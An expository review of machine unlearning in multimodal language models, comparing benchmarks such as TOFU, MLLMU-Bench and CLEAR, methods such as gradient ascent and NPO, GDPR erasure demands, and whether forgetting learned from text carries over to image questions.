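# Failures of machine unlearning in multimodal language models

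## What it means for a model to forget a person

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some chosen data had never been in its training. The motive is usually privacy, when someone wants their details removed and retraining a large model from scratch without them would cost too much. Researchers first studied unlearning in classifiers, then in language models, and more recently in multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In 2024 three benchmarks, MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR and FIUBench, tested existing methods on mostly invented people, each with personal details and a portrait. The methods left much of the targeted knowledge in place or damaged the rest of the model.

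### A name and a face

A multimodal language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the picture shows. A projector, often a single linear layer, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture and the user's question as one sequence and produces the answer. Developers train the assembled model on images paired with questions and answers, which links a thing's appearance to what the language model already encodes about it.

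A user can ask for somebody's home address by typing the person's name, which involves only the language model, or by showing a photograph and asking where the person lives, which involves the encoder, the projector and the language model. In *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier studies of the models' inner workings to split the photograph route into two steps. Identification, which matches the face to a person, happens mainly in the encoder and projector. Extraction, which retrieves facts about that person, happens mainly in the language model. If that is right, the address is stored in the language model and both routes retrieve it from there. An unlearning method can then break the link from face to person while anybody who types the name can still get the address.

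Much of the demand for deletion comes from European law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), entitles people to have their personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims, among others. Unlike a database, a model has no row to delete. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, leaves whether a model contains personal data at all to case-by-case assessment. The Board holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that a model counts as anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting the data directly from the model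 and the risk of someone obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators should weigh all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. The Board mentions unlearning techniques among the measures that can reduce the impact on individuals, but does not go as far as accepting them as erasure.

### The reference model

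Researchers judge whether a model has forgotten something by comparing it with a model that never learned it. They divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, whose knowledge it should keep. The original model is trained on both sets, while a reference model is trained only on the retain set. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the unlearned model matches the reference model on the forget set and still does well on everything else.

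Matching a model that never saw the person is a better standard than requiring silence or wrong answers, because such a model still guesses and is sometimes right. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, report ROUGE-L scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Their reference model scores between 37 and 40 on questions about people it never encountered, while the original model scores above 95. An unlearned model that scores 0 has overshot, because it scores well below a model that never learned about those people.

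Nobody has a reference model for a large commercial model, because unlearning is meant to avoid having to train one. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) to add a small set of invented facts to an existing model. The reference model is then a second copy fine-tuned without the forget set, which takes little compute to produce.

### The main methods

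Ordinary training lowers a loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer. L(forget) and L(retain) denote this loss on the forget set and the retain set. The common unlearning methods all continue training from the original model, but they minimise different quantities.

| Method | Quantity that training minimises |
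| --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | −L(forget) |
| Gradient difference | −L(forget) + L(retain) |
| KL minimisation | −L(forget) + KL(retain) |
| Training to refuse | L(refusal) + L(retain) |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) |

KL(retain) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set have drifted from the original model's. L(refusal) is the loss on the forget-set questions with replies like "I'm not sure" in place of the true answers. In the NPO row, p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models assign to the correct answer, and β is a positive constant.

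The −L(forget) term in the top three rows has no lower bound, so training keeps pushing the probability of the correct answer towards zero long after the fact has gone. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this by using gradient ascent with a KL term to remove a document about Isaac Newton. After five passes over the data, the model declines to answer when asked when Newton was born, as intended, but it also declines for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who appears in neither set. It still answers for Aristotle, who is in the retain set. After ten passes, it responds to all three questions by repeating the word "Christmas", apparently because Newton was born on Christmas Day.

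NPO limits this because its push fades once p is well below p₀, where the ratio and the logarithm are both close to zero. As β approaches zero, the fading disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent, as the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) also points out. Lizzo and Heck credit NPO only with slowing the collapse, not with preventing it.

Training a model to refuse avoids the runaway loss because the model learns a new answer in the ordinary way. But a model that says "I'm not sure" may still encode the original answer. If so, the answer has been suppressed rather than removed, since removal would leave nothing in the model from which to restore it.

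### TOFU, the benchmark with invented authors

Most later work evaluates unlearning with a design from *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs about details such as birthplace, parents, genre and prizes. Because these authors are fictitious, no model can have learned about them in earlier training. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two text-only models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs, then applied unlearning to 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 percent).

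The measure of forgetting is computed from the truth ratio. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. They use a paraphrase so that memorization of one wording does not distort the result. They raise the probability of each answer to the power of one over its length in tokens, so that long answers are not penalized. The truth ratio is the average of these adjusted probabilities for the wrong answers, divided by the adjusted probability of the paraphrase.

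As an example with invented numbers, suppose the original model gives the correct paraphrase 0.40 and the five wrong answers 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. The wrong answers average 0.08, so the truth ratio is 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.2, meaning the correct paraphrase scores five times as high as the average wrong answer. Suppose that after unlearning, the correct paraphrase drops to 0.10 and the wrong answers average 0.09. The ratio is now 0.9, and the correct paraphrase scores only slightly higher than the average wrong answer.

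Whether 0.9 is the right ratio after unlearning depends on the reference model. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the ratio for every forget-set question with both the unlearned model and the reference model, then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test draws a cumulative curve for each set, showing the share of ratios at or below each value, and finds the largest vertical gap between the curves. Its p-value, called the forget quality, is roughly the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A forget quality close to 1 means the test detects no difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the authors, while a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence that the two differ.

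The scores are p-values, so they depend on the number of questions. The 1 percent set has 40 questions and the 10 percent set has 400. By the formula in TOFU's appendix, a model fails at the 0.05 level with a gap of about 0.30 on the small set, but only about 0.10 on the large one. Ji and colleagues report that the original model, which has unlearned nothing, gets a forget quality of about 0.001 at 1 percent and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ at 10 percent.

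The second score, model utility, measures how well the model keeps the knowledge it should retain. It combines three measures (the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE-L and a rescaled truth ratio) on three sets of questions: the retained invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so one figure near zero makes the whole score low. Forget quality has to be read alongside model utility because a model reduced to gibberish can easily pass the test for forgetting, since it gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities.

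Maini and colleagues tried every method in the table except NPO, and none unlearned effectively. On the 1 percent set, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, and training for ten passes instead of five did not help. On the larger sets, some runs reached high forget quality, but the models became unusable. One answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that trailed off into "running running running". With gradient difference on the 5 percent set, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated most, those about real authors less, and those about world facts hardly at all.

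### How the scores have moved since

Reported scores were much better by June 2024. Ji and colleagues tested NPO with an added retain loss on the 10 percent set and got a forget quality of 0.29 and a model utility of 0.53, down from the original model's 0.62. Their own method reached a forget quality of 0.48 and lost no utility. It trains a small assistant model to remember only the forget set, then subtracts the assistant's output scores from those of the original model. But the original weights are unchanged, so anyone with direct access to them could skip the subtraction and recover the facts.

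The 2026 papers differ on how far this progress goes. Lizzo and Heck, who set the passing threshold at 0.1, find that the older methods fail at every size, that NPO passes at every size but loses more and more utility, and that their own method, UNLEARN, passes with utility almost intact. (Their survey describes forget quality as a comparison with the original model, whereas TOFU compares with the reference model.) In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), only NPO and the paper's own method achieve meaningful forgetting of the 10 percent set on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. In November 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues reported in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* that their own method beat all the others they tested, but its best forget quality was 0.054 on the 1 percent set, just above the 0.05 threshold, and less than 0.000001 on the 5 percent set.

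Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. For NPO on Llama-2-7B with the 5 percent set, Ji and colleagues list a forget quality of 0.68, while Wang, Liu and colleagues list 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is probably partly because the two teams stopped unlearning at different points. Ji and colleagues report the pass with the highest forget quality, by which point NPO's utility had fallen to 0.19. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' paper, it was still 0.53. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) chooses the settings with the highest harmonic mean of forget quality and utility, which rules out both a badly damaged model and one that has barely forgotten. Without a rule like this, a TOFU score is worth comparing only with others from the same paper.

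Forget quality is based on the probabilities a model gives to answers when the question comes in its usual form. Even a perfect score does not show whether the model would reveal the knowledge if the question took another form, or whether the knowledge would come back after further training, so each needs a separate test.

### Forgetting the face or forgetting the person

In TOFU, the model should forget everything about the chosen authors. This goal is clear enough because the authors are described only in text. When a benchmark adds portraits, researchers disagree about what the model should forget.

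Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUNLEARNER*, argue for a narrow target. After unlearning, the model should fail to recognise the person in a picture, but it should still handle everything else in pictures and answer everything it could about the person from text alone. They reason that multimodal unlearning should remove the visual link because that is what a multimodal model adds to a language model. Wang, Niu and colleagues adopt the same target and count unlearning as successful if the model fails a question asked with the image but still answers it without the image. The wider target extends TOFU's aim to images and requires that the facts become unreachable through either images or text.

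Whether an unlearning result is good or bad can depend on whether the goal is to forget the whole person or only to stop answering image questions about them. Huo and colleagues ran gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal model, using image questions about the people in MLLMU-Bench's forget set. Accuracy on those image questions fell from 45.8 to 43.2 percent, and accuracy on text questions about the same people fell further, from 38.4 to 32.5 percent. Huo and colleagues count the drop on text questions as damage, but if the goal were to forget the whole person, it would be the more successful of the two results.

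The narrow target looks insufficient for a request under Article 17. Wang, Niu and colleagues give a home address as an example of the textual knowledge that their method preserves. A model could meet their criterion and still give the address to anyone who typed the person's name, which seems to conflict with the EDPB's condition about queries. The narrow target makes more sense when the threat is a stranger who photographs somebody in the street to find out who they are. A correct answer to a text question about the person therefore counts as properly retained knowledge under the narrow target, but as residual knowledge, a failure to forget, under the wider one.

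## How much the 2024 methods left behind on MLLMU-Bench

MLLMU-Bench has a wider goal, which is to make a model forget the whole person. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) pairs 500 computer-generated faces with biographies that GPT-4o wrote to suit them. Each biography includes a birthplace, job, salary, medical conditions, parents' occupations and details such as a pet's name. The benchmark also includes 153 real celebrities, whom the models already know from earlier training. Each person comes with seven questions that include the portrait and seven in text alone, although the paper's totals work out to nine of each.

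More than half of the questions are multiple choice. Others require a free-form answer, which Liu and colleagues score with ROUGE-L and with a factual accuracy rating from 1 to 10 by GPT-4o. The rest are fill-in-the-blank sentences, where only an exact match counts.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, on all the invented people, then tried to make the models unlearn 5, 10 or 15 percent of them (25, 50 or 75 people). These people are the forget set, and the other invented people are the retain set. A separate test set shows the forget-set people in new poses and rewords the questions. The celebrities appear in neither the fine-tuning nor the unlearning, so their scores show whether the models lose older knowledge. Four of the five methods are gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO. The fifth is a system prompt that tells the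 model not to generate personal information, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### Forgetting and general damage

Gradient ascent on LLaVA, with 5 percent of the people to forget, lowered accuracy about as much on the retain set as on the forget set. On the forget set, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51.70 to 44.40 percent and fill-in-the-blank accuracy from 25.81 to 17.19 percent. On the retain set, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 46.11 to 39.09 percent and fill-in-the-blank accuracy from 27.83 to 18.96 percent.

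The loss on the retain set is a rough estimate of how much the procedure damages knowledge about people in general. On that estimate, only about 0.3 of the 7.3 points lost on the forget set's multiple-choice questions come from forgetting the chosen people specifically. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, the retain set lost slightly more than the forget set. The free answers follow the same pattern. The average mark GPT-4o gave them fell from 6.78 to 3.38 on the forget set and from 6.41 to 2.97 on the retain set.

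The larger forget sets are less tidy. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that gradient ascent cost each group.

| Model and share forgotten | Multiple choice: forget set | Retain set | Celebrities | Blanks: forget set | Retain set | Celebrities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA, 5% | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| LLaVA, 10% | 5.3 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
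| LLaVA, 15% | 10.9 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Idefics2, 10% | 16.7 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Idefics2, 15% | 16.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 15.2 | 13.9 | 6.1 |

On LLaVA, general damage explains most of the loss at every size. The 15 percent split has the widest gap on multiple choice, 3.3 points, but accuracy there fell more on the celebrities than on the people the model was supposed to forget. Idefics2 forgot more selectively, and general damage accounts for only about half of its loss on multiple choice. (The table omits Idefics2's 5 percent results because several of them match LLaVA's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.) Small gaps mean little, because the 5 percent forget set has at most about 250 multiple-choice questions and sampling alone can move an accuracy by about 3 points.

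Some of the other methods look better if only the forget and retain sets are compared. Gradient difference keeps training on the retain set while it unlearns, which protects the people in that set. With 10 percent forgotten on LLaVA, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 7.6 points on the forget set and 3.0 on the retain set, but by 10.9 on the celebrities, who were not in the training data. NPO came closest to selective forgetting at 15 percent, where accuracy fell by 6.4, 1.2 and 3.7 points on the same three sets. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, though, its accuracy fell by nearly the same amount on the forget and retain sets (6.0 and 5.2 points). The system prompt did little damage but also caused little forgetting. At 5 percent, LLaVA still filled in 23.8 percent of the forget set's blanks correctly, down from 25.8.

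Sample answers in the paper illustrate both failures. Clara Schaefer, a software engineer with a parrot called Kiwi, is in the forget set. After KL minimisation or NPO, LLaVA still names her profession from her photograph and fills in the parrot's name. After gradient ascent it calls her an environmental scientist, which counts as forgetting, but it also answers "1000000" when asked for the favourite hobby of Amelia Kuznetsov, who is in the retain set. *MLLMEraser* (2025), which proposes a competing method, gives a similar example of a retained person who lives in Munich. The model says she lives in Zurich after gradient difference, Toronto after KL minimisation and Malmö after NPO, and after gradient ascent it just repeats a meaningless string.

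### Unlearning from text alone

Liu and colleagues also ran two versions of gradient ascent on LLaVA, one unlearning from portraits and text together and the other from text alone. On multiple-choice questions, each version lowered accuracy more when the question's format matched the data it had unlearned from, with the portrait for the first and text only for the second. On free-response and fill-in-the-blank questions, the text-only version produced the larger drop, with or without the portrait in the question.

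Text-only unlearning caused a bigger drop on the forget set, but it also did worse on the retain set and the celebrities, and Liu and colleagues report that it collapsed faster even after careful tuning. They suggest that text plays the central part in how these models reach an answer, so changes made through text spread further. The bigger drop on the forget set may then be partly due to general damage. The paper shows these comparisons only as charts, which makes it hard to work out how much of the drop was selective.

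### The missing reference model

After gradient ascent, LLaVA still answers 44 percent of the forget set's multiple-choice questions correctly. Some of that score may reflect guessing rather than residual knowledge. The paper gives no chance level, but its sample questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Against that baseline, unlearning reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 27 points above chance to 19.

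Random guessing is probably too low a baseline, though. One sample question asks where Hiroshi Yamamoto, born in Kyoto, got his degree, and the options include Kyoto University, Harvard and the Technical University of Munich. A model that had never seen his profile might well pick Kyoto University if the question named him. GPT-4o wrote the biographies to fit the faces, so a model may also be able to infer some answers from the photographs. TOFU accounts for guessing with its reference model, but MLLMU-Bench's main results do not include one.

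| | TOFU | MLLMU-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Text | Text, with or without a portrait |
| Data | 200 invented authors, 20 questions each | 500 invented people and 153 celebrities, at least 14 questions each |
| Reference model | Yes, and forget quality depends on it | Only as a component of NPO, with no scores reported |
| Measure of forgetting | Statistical test of truth ratios against the reference model | Drop in accuracy, ROUGE-L and factual marks from the original model |

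The omission is odd because Liu and colleagues did fine-tune a model on the retain set alone. They used it inside NPO, in place of the original model in the standard formula. Its accuracy on the forget set would have shown how well a model can score by guessing. Images don't make this baseline especially difficult to produce, since *PEBench* (2025), another benchmark of invented people with pictures, trained a model of this kind and treated its scores as the goal.

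*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) has since added a reference model to the 10 percent split. It combines several measures into a forgetting score between 0 and 1, where higher means more forgotten. The original model, with full knowledge, scores 0.687, and the reference model, with none, scores 0.696. That gap of 0.009 is too small for the score to reveal much about partial forgetting. Gradient ascent scores 0.774, well above the reference model, and its utility is 0.066, compared with 0.421 for the original model. Three methods even beat the reference model on the paper's overall score, which also counts utility and resistance to attacks.

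The question formats are part of the problem. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two groups of LLaVA models, one with the target facts and one without, and tested how well each measure tells the groups apart. They report the probability that a model with the facts scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability is 0.60 for multiple-choice accuracy, 0.63 for fill-in-the-blank accuracy, 0.87 for ROUGE-L and 0.99 for TOFU's statistical comparison. The two accuracies that Liu and colleagues rely on most are therefore weak evidence of whether a model has the facts.

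### Whether the models ever learned the facts

The separation may be this weak because the original models had learned very little. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of both MLLMU-Bench and FIUBench in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*. They argue that testing whether unlearning removes facts is meaningless if the model never learned them during fine-tuning.

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on each benchmark and measured the probability it gave the correct name after the words "The name of the person in the image is". The geometric mean probability per token was about 10 percent for the invented people in MLLMU-Bench and 4 percent for those in FIUBench. It was far higher for real public figures, who were already covered in the model's original training. They then used causal tracing, which corrupts the model's processing of a question and restores it layer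 by layer to see which layers bring back the correct answer. A few layers clearly did so for the public figures, but the effect was faint and scattered for the invented people.

They blame two features of the training data. First, it has too little repetition. When they trained on a single invented person with between 20 and 200 questions, exact recall rose steeply with the number of questions. Second, the questions rarely name the person, so the model has to learn to recognise the face and recall the fact at the same time. Recall was best when 70 percent of the training questions included the person's name.

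The original scores in MLLMU-Bench support Kwon and colleagues. Before any unlearning, LLaVA filled in only about 26 percent of the blanks correctly, and Idefics2 under half. However, Kwon and colleagues describe the benchmark differently from Liu and colleagues' paper, listing one question per person and no test set, so their fine-tuning may not reproduce the original models exactly.

Their own benchmark, ReMem, has 20 invented people with 100 images and 100 questions each. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives the exact fact in 91.5 percent of answers, up from 13.3 percent before, and in 81.3 percent when the images and questions are new. With four of the 20 people to forget, unlearning then looks quite different. These are the percentages of exact facts in the answers to questions that name the person:

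| Method | Retain set | Forget set | Forget set, new images and questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 56.7 | 27.1 | 35.7 |
| Gradient difference | 74.6 | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| KL minimisation | 56.7 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| NPO | 50.5 | 21.8 | 32.1 |

So the methods can single people out once there is something to forget. Gradient difference leaves a 46-point gap between the people to keep and the people to forget. But gradient ascent and NPO also erase more than a third of what the model knew about everyone else. More residual knowledge appears when the question takes another form. On new images and questions, the model still produces more than 30 percent of the facts after every method, compared with 13 percent for a model that never learned them. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B retained more about both groups under the same settings. *AIM* (2026), which covers both MLLMU-Bench and ReMem,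 reports gradient ascent and NPO after a single pass over the data because both "tend to collapse rapidly" on the usual schedule.

Kwon and colleagues go further and suggest that NPO only masks the facts. They measure exposure, which ranks the true answer against all the other values in the dataset, such as every other job, by the probability the model assigns to each. An exposure of 100 means the true answer comes first, and 0 means it comes last. They consider the exposure after NPO, about 52, to be high, but a model with no knowledge of the facts would rank the true answer at random and score about 50 on average, so 52 is close to ideal.

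### General damage when the facts are well learned

Under-learning cannot explain all the general damage, because gradient ascent also harms facts that a model has learned almost perfectly. *OFFSIDE* (2025) tests unlearning on transfer rumours about 80 Premier League footballers, using real photographs. Its main score for free answers runs from 0 to 1 and averages four measures of word overlap. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.97 on the forget set and 0.95 on the retain set. Gradient ascent lowered these scores to 0.62 and 0.63, and NPO lowered them to 0.55 and 0.57, so each method damaged both sets about equally. KL minimisation (0.03 and 0.86) and training to refuse (0.12 and 0.91) were far more selective.

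That selectivity appeared only in free answers. On four-option questions about the same rumours, the model trained to refuse still picked the right answer 62.9 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the original model, at 64.4 percent. Qwen scored 49.4 percent before it had seen the training data, partly because the players are real.

*OFFSIDE* concludes that unlearning works largely through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old knowledge when they train on something new. To test this, it trained the original model on new facts about the same players, without any unlearning, and recorded which answers the model lost. These overlapped with the answers lost to unlearning by 71 percent for gradient ascent and by 48 to 60 percent for gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO. This fits the pattern on MLLMU-Bench, but the paper does not report how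 much overlap to expect by chance, and two models that each lose a lot of answers will share many of those losses anyway.

They also gave the unlearned models the same fresh training, and some of the lost answers came back. In the model unlearned with KL minimisation, the average factual score on the forget set rose from 0.57 to 4.55 out of 10. The team takes this as proof that the methods only conceal the rumours. However, eight of the 14 questions about each photograph concern facts like height and date of birth, which are the same in every photograph of a player, so the fresh training taught many of the forget-set answers again. Attempts to recover knowledge from models unlearned on MLLMU-Bench need to be checked for the same problem.

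### Repeated deletions

All these experiments delete one batch of people, but a company would receive deletion requests continually. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) divided 127 real people, animals, buildings, films and other subjects into four batches and had LLaVA-1.6-7B unlearn them one after another. They used only questions that the model could answer before unlearning. GPT-4o then scored the correctness of the model's answers about the subjects it was meant to retain, from 0 to 1.

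One round of gradient ascent lowered that grade to 0.12 for the first batch, and by the third round it was 0. With NPO, the grade fell from 0.24 to 0 in two rounds. Restricting the updates to the language model or to the vision components did not prevent the collapse. With MLLMU-Bench's celebrities split into three batches, gradient ascent took the grade from 0.32 to 0.12 to 0.01.

Li and colleagues' score for forgetting also falls, from 0.38 to 0.01 for gradient ascent on the first batch. This drop does not show that the deleted knowledge returned, because GPT-4o gives credit only for a proper refusal, and a model that has broken down into repetitive nonsense no longer refuses properly. Training to refuse avoids this breakdown, but the model increasingly refused questions about everything, so over four rounds its forgetting score rose from 0.56 to 0.70 while its grade for correct answers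 fell from 0.51 to 0.27.

Li and colleagues' own method avoids the accumulation by leaving the original weights unchanged. It trains a separate small add-on for each batch to refuse questions about that batch, and a second model reads every question and switches on the matching add-on. Correctness for the first batch stays at 0.93 through all four rounds. As with Ji and colleagues' assistant model, the original weights still hold every fact, so the protection fails if someone gets direct access to them. It also fails if the second model does not recognise who or what the question is about.

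## Whether forgetting in text carries over to images

Cross-modal transfer is the extent to which unlearning done with one kind of input, text or images, also holds when a user asks for the same thing with the other. Text is much cheaper to collect than matched sets of photographs and questions, and if unlearning from text alone were enough, a company could remove a person from a multimodal model without gathering pictures of them. Text-only unlearning on MLLMU-Bench also lowered scores on portrait questions, which gave some hope that this could work. Experiments since 2024 have found strong transfer from text to images for harmful content and very little for facts.

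### The argument that text is enough

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argue from the way these models work:

1. The projector converts every image into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words.
2. The language model produces every answer, whether or not the question came with an image.
3. Unlearning with text changes the language model so that it stops producing the targeted content.
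4. The model should therefore stop producing that content in answers about images too.

The conclusion also depends on the language model handling a photograph and a name in the same way. Both become vectors in the same space, but the vectors are different, and the model may process them differently when retrieving a fact. Training it on text to forget the fact could then stop it from recalling the fact when given the name, but not when given the photograph.

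Chakraborty and colleagues tested the argument on harmful content rather than personal facts. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on text with a loss that combined gradient ascent on harmful answers, training to refuse the same requests, and a KL term on harmless questions. They updated only the language model's weights. On one set of harmful requests that included images, the share of answers that an automatic safety classifier marked as harmful fell from 75.7 to 7.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.9 to 2.1 percent for LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on ordinary image questions barely changed.

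Unlearning with images and text took over six times as long as unlearning with text alone and worked less well, with 28.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers still harmful afterward. This is weak evidence against using images because, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge, the image data covered a narrower range of harms.

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether unlearning carries over from text to images and from images to text. After text unlearning, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 0.4 percent of harmful image inputs. After image unlearning, it still gave harmful answers to 13.9 percent of harmful text requests, down from 36.1 percent in the original model. The same rate after image unlearning was 9.7 percent for IDEFICS and 2.8 percent for InstructBLIP, which compresses every image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model.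 Balaji and colleagues think this bottleneck ties images and text more closely together.

They also varied which part of each model the image unlearning could change. Responses to text requests became less harmful when it changed the language model, but not when it changed only the image encoder or only the part that connects the encoder to the language model. This supports the idea that the harmful behaviour is in the language model.

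The exact rates are uncertain because the text test had only 72 requests and the classifier missed about half of the answers that human annotators judged harmful. But the finding that forgetting transfers from text to images does not depend on the classifier. When Balaji and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, the rate of harmful replies to image inputs was still below 5 percent on all three models.

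### Adding faces to TOFU's authors

The closest comparison with text-only unlearning of personal facts is *CLEAR*, in which Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) gave faces to TOFU's 200 invented authors. They matched each author with a computer-generated face of a suitable age, gender and ethnicity, then used an image generator to place that face in scenes from the author's life. This produced 3,770 captioned pictures to go with TOFU's 4,000 text questions. They fine-tuned a LLaVA model on both and tried 11 methods of unlearning 20 of the authors.

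CLEAR's forget metric combines word overlap, the probability of the correct answer and the truth ratio into a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means the model still knows more about the authors it should have forgotten. The retain metric does the same for the other authors. For forget quality, Dontsov and colleagues replace TOFU's p-value with one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance measures how far apart two distributions are, so a score of 1 means the truth ratios are distributed identically.

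| Model or method | Forget metric | Retain metric | Forget quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Original model | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| LLMU | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Training to refuse | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

LLMU uses nearly the same three-part loss as Chakraborty and colleagues. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. Of the methods that preserved knowledge of the other authors, DPO came closest to the reference model on the forget metric, scoring 0.22 against 0.19. No method improved on the original model's forget quality of 0.85, and the only two that equalled it had forgotten nothing. DPO brought the average score close to the reference model's but did not make the distribution of truth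 ratios any more similar.

Forget quality is not very informative here, because a model with full knowledge scores 0.85. When Dontsov and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2-VL-2B, the original model scored 0.97. The forget metric separates the models better. On Qwen2-VL-2B, it was 0.40 for the original model and 0.05 for the reference model, and no method that preserved knowledge of the other authors brought it below 0.32.

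A method's success on text was a poor predictor of its success with pictures. On TOFU's text alone, training to refuse lowered the score from 0.42 to 0.24, matching the reference model. With pictures included, it lowered the score only from 0.35 to 0.33, against a target of 0.19. DPO changed nothing on text but did best with pictures. Dontsov and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.7 between the methods' forget scores on TOFU and on CLEAR. However, the scores they list alongside it for six methods give a slightly negative correlation, so the 0.7 is weak evidence that text results carry over to images.

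Another of their experiments tests transfer more directly, by having each method unlearn from text alone, pictures alone, or both, then measuring forgetting largely through captions and questions about pictures. After unlearning from text alone, the forget metric was 0.39 for training to refuse, 0.40 for LLMU and 0.42 for DPO, all above the original model's 0.35. NPO did better, lowering it to 0.29 while preserving what the model knew about the other authors. These numbers may be unreliable, because the runs that used both text and pictures disagree with the main results for several methods. Gradient difference, for example, has a forget metric of 0.37 and a retain metric of 0.51 in this experiment, but zero for both in the main results.

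### The same fact by name and by photograph

A cleaner test changes only how the question identifies its subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, built the benchmark UNLINK-VL from 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models recognise both by name and by picture. For each of about 11,900 facts, one question names the subject and another replaces the name with a photograph. They ran unlearning once on written passages and once on matching passages with photographs, then tested the models with photographs they had not seen during unlearning.

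The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly before and after NPO training that could change all its weights. Two-step questions depend on an intermediate fact, such as a singer's birthplace when the question asks which state the singer was born in.

| Unlearned with | Asked with | Target facts | Reworded questions | Two-step questions | Facts to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
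| Text | Text | 85.1 → 49.8 | 82.0 → 55.6 | 69.7 → 53.1 | 82.3 → 67.4 |
| Text | Image | 82.6 → 71.0 | 79.4 → 69.4 | 66.9 → 61.8 | 80.8 → 68.9 |
| Image and text | Image | 82.6 → 45.2 | 79.4 → 53.8 | 66.9 → 50.7 | 80.8 → 66.1 |
| Image and text | Text | 85.1 → 62.9 | 82.0 → 66.3 | 69.7 → 57.8 | 82.3 → 69.8 |

Text-only unlearning cut accuracy by 41 percent on text questions (35.3 of 85.1 points) but by only 14 percent on image questions (11.6 of 82.6 points). Anyone who tested the model only on text would greatly overestimate how much it had forgotten.

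The 14 percent drop on the target facts looks like general damage rather than forgetting that carried over, because accuracy on image questions about the facts the model was meant to keep fell by 15 percent. The other methods followed the same pattern. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran four methods, each in two versions, and after text-only unlearning, accuracy on image questions never fell more than 2.6 points further for the target facts than for the retained facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a later comparison of existing methods, also found that many configurations damage retained knowledge as much as they remove the target knowledge, unless researchers tune the settings for each method.

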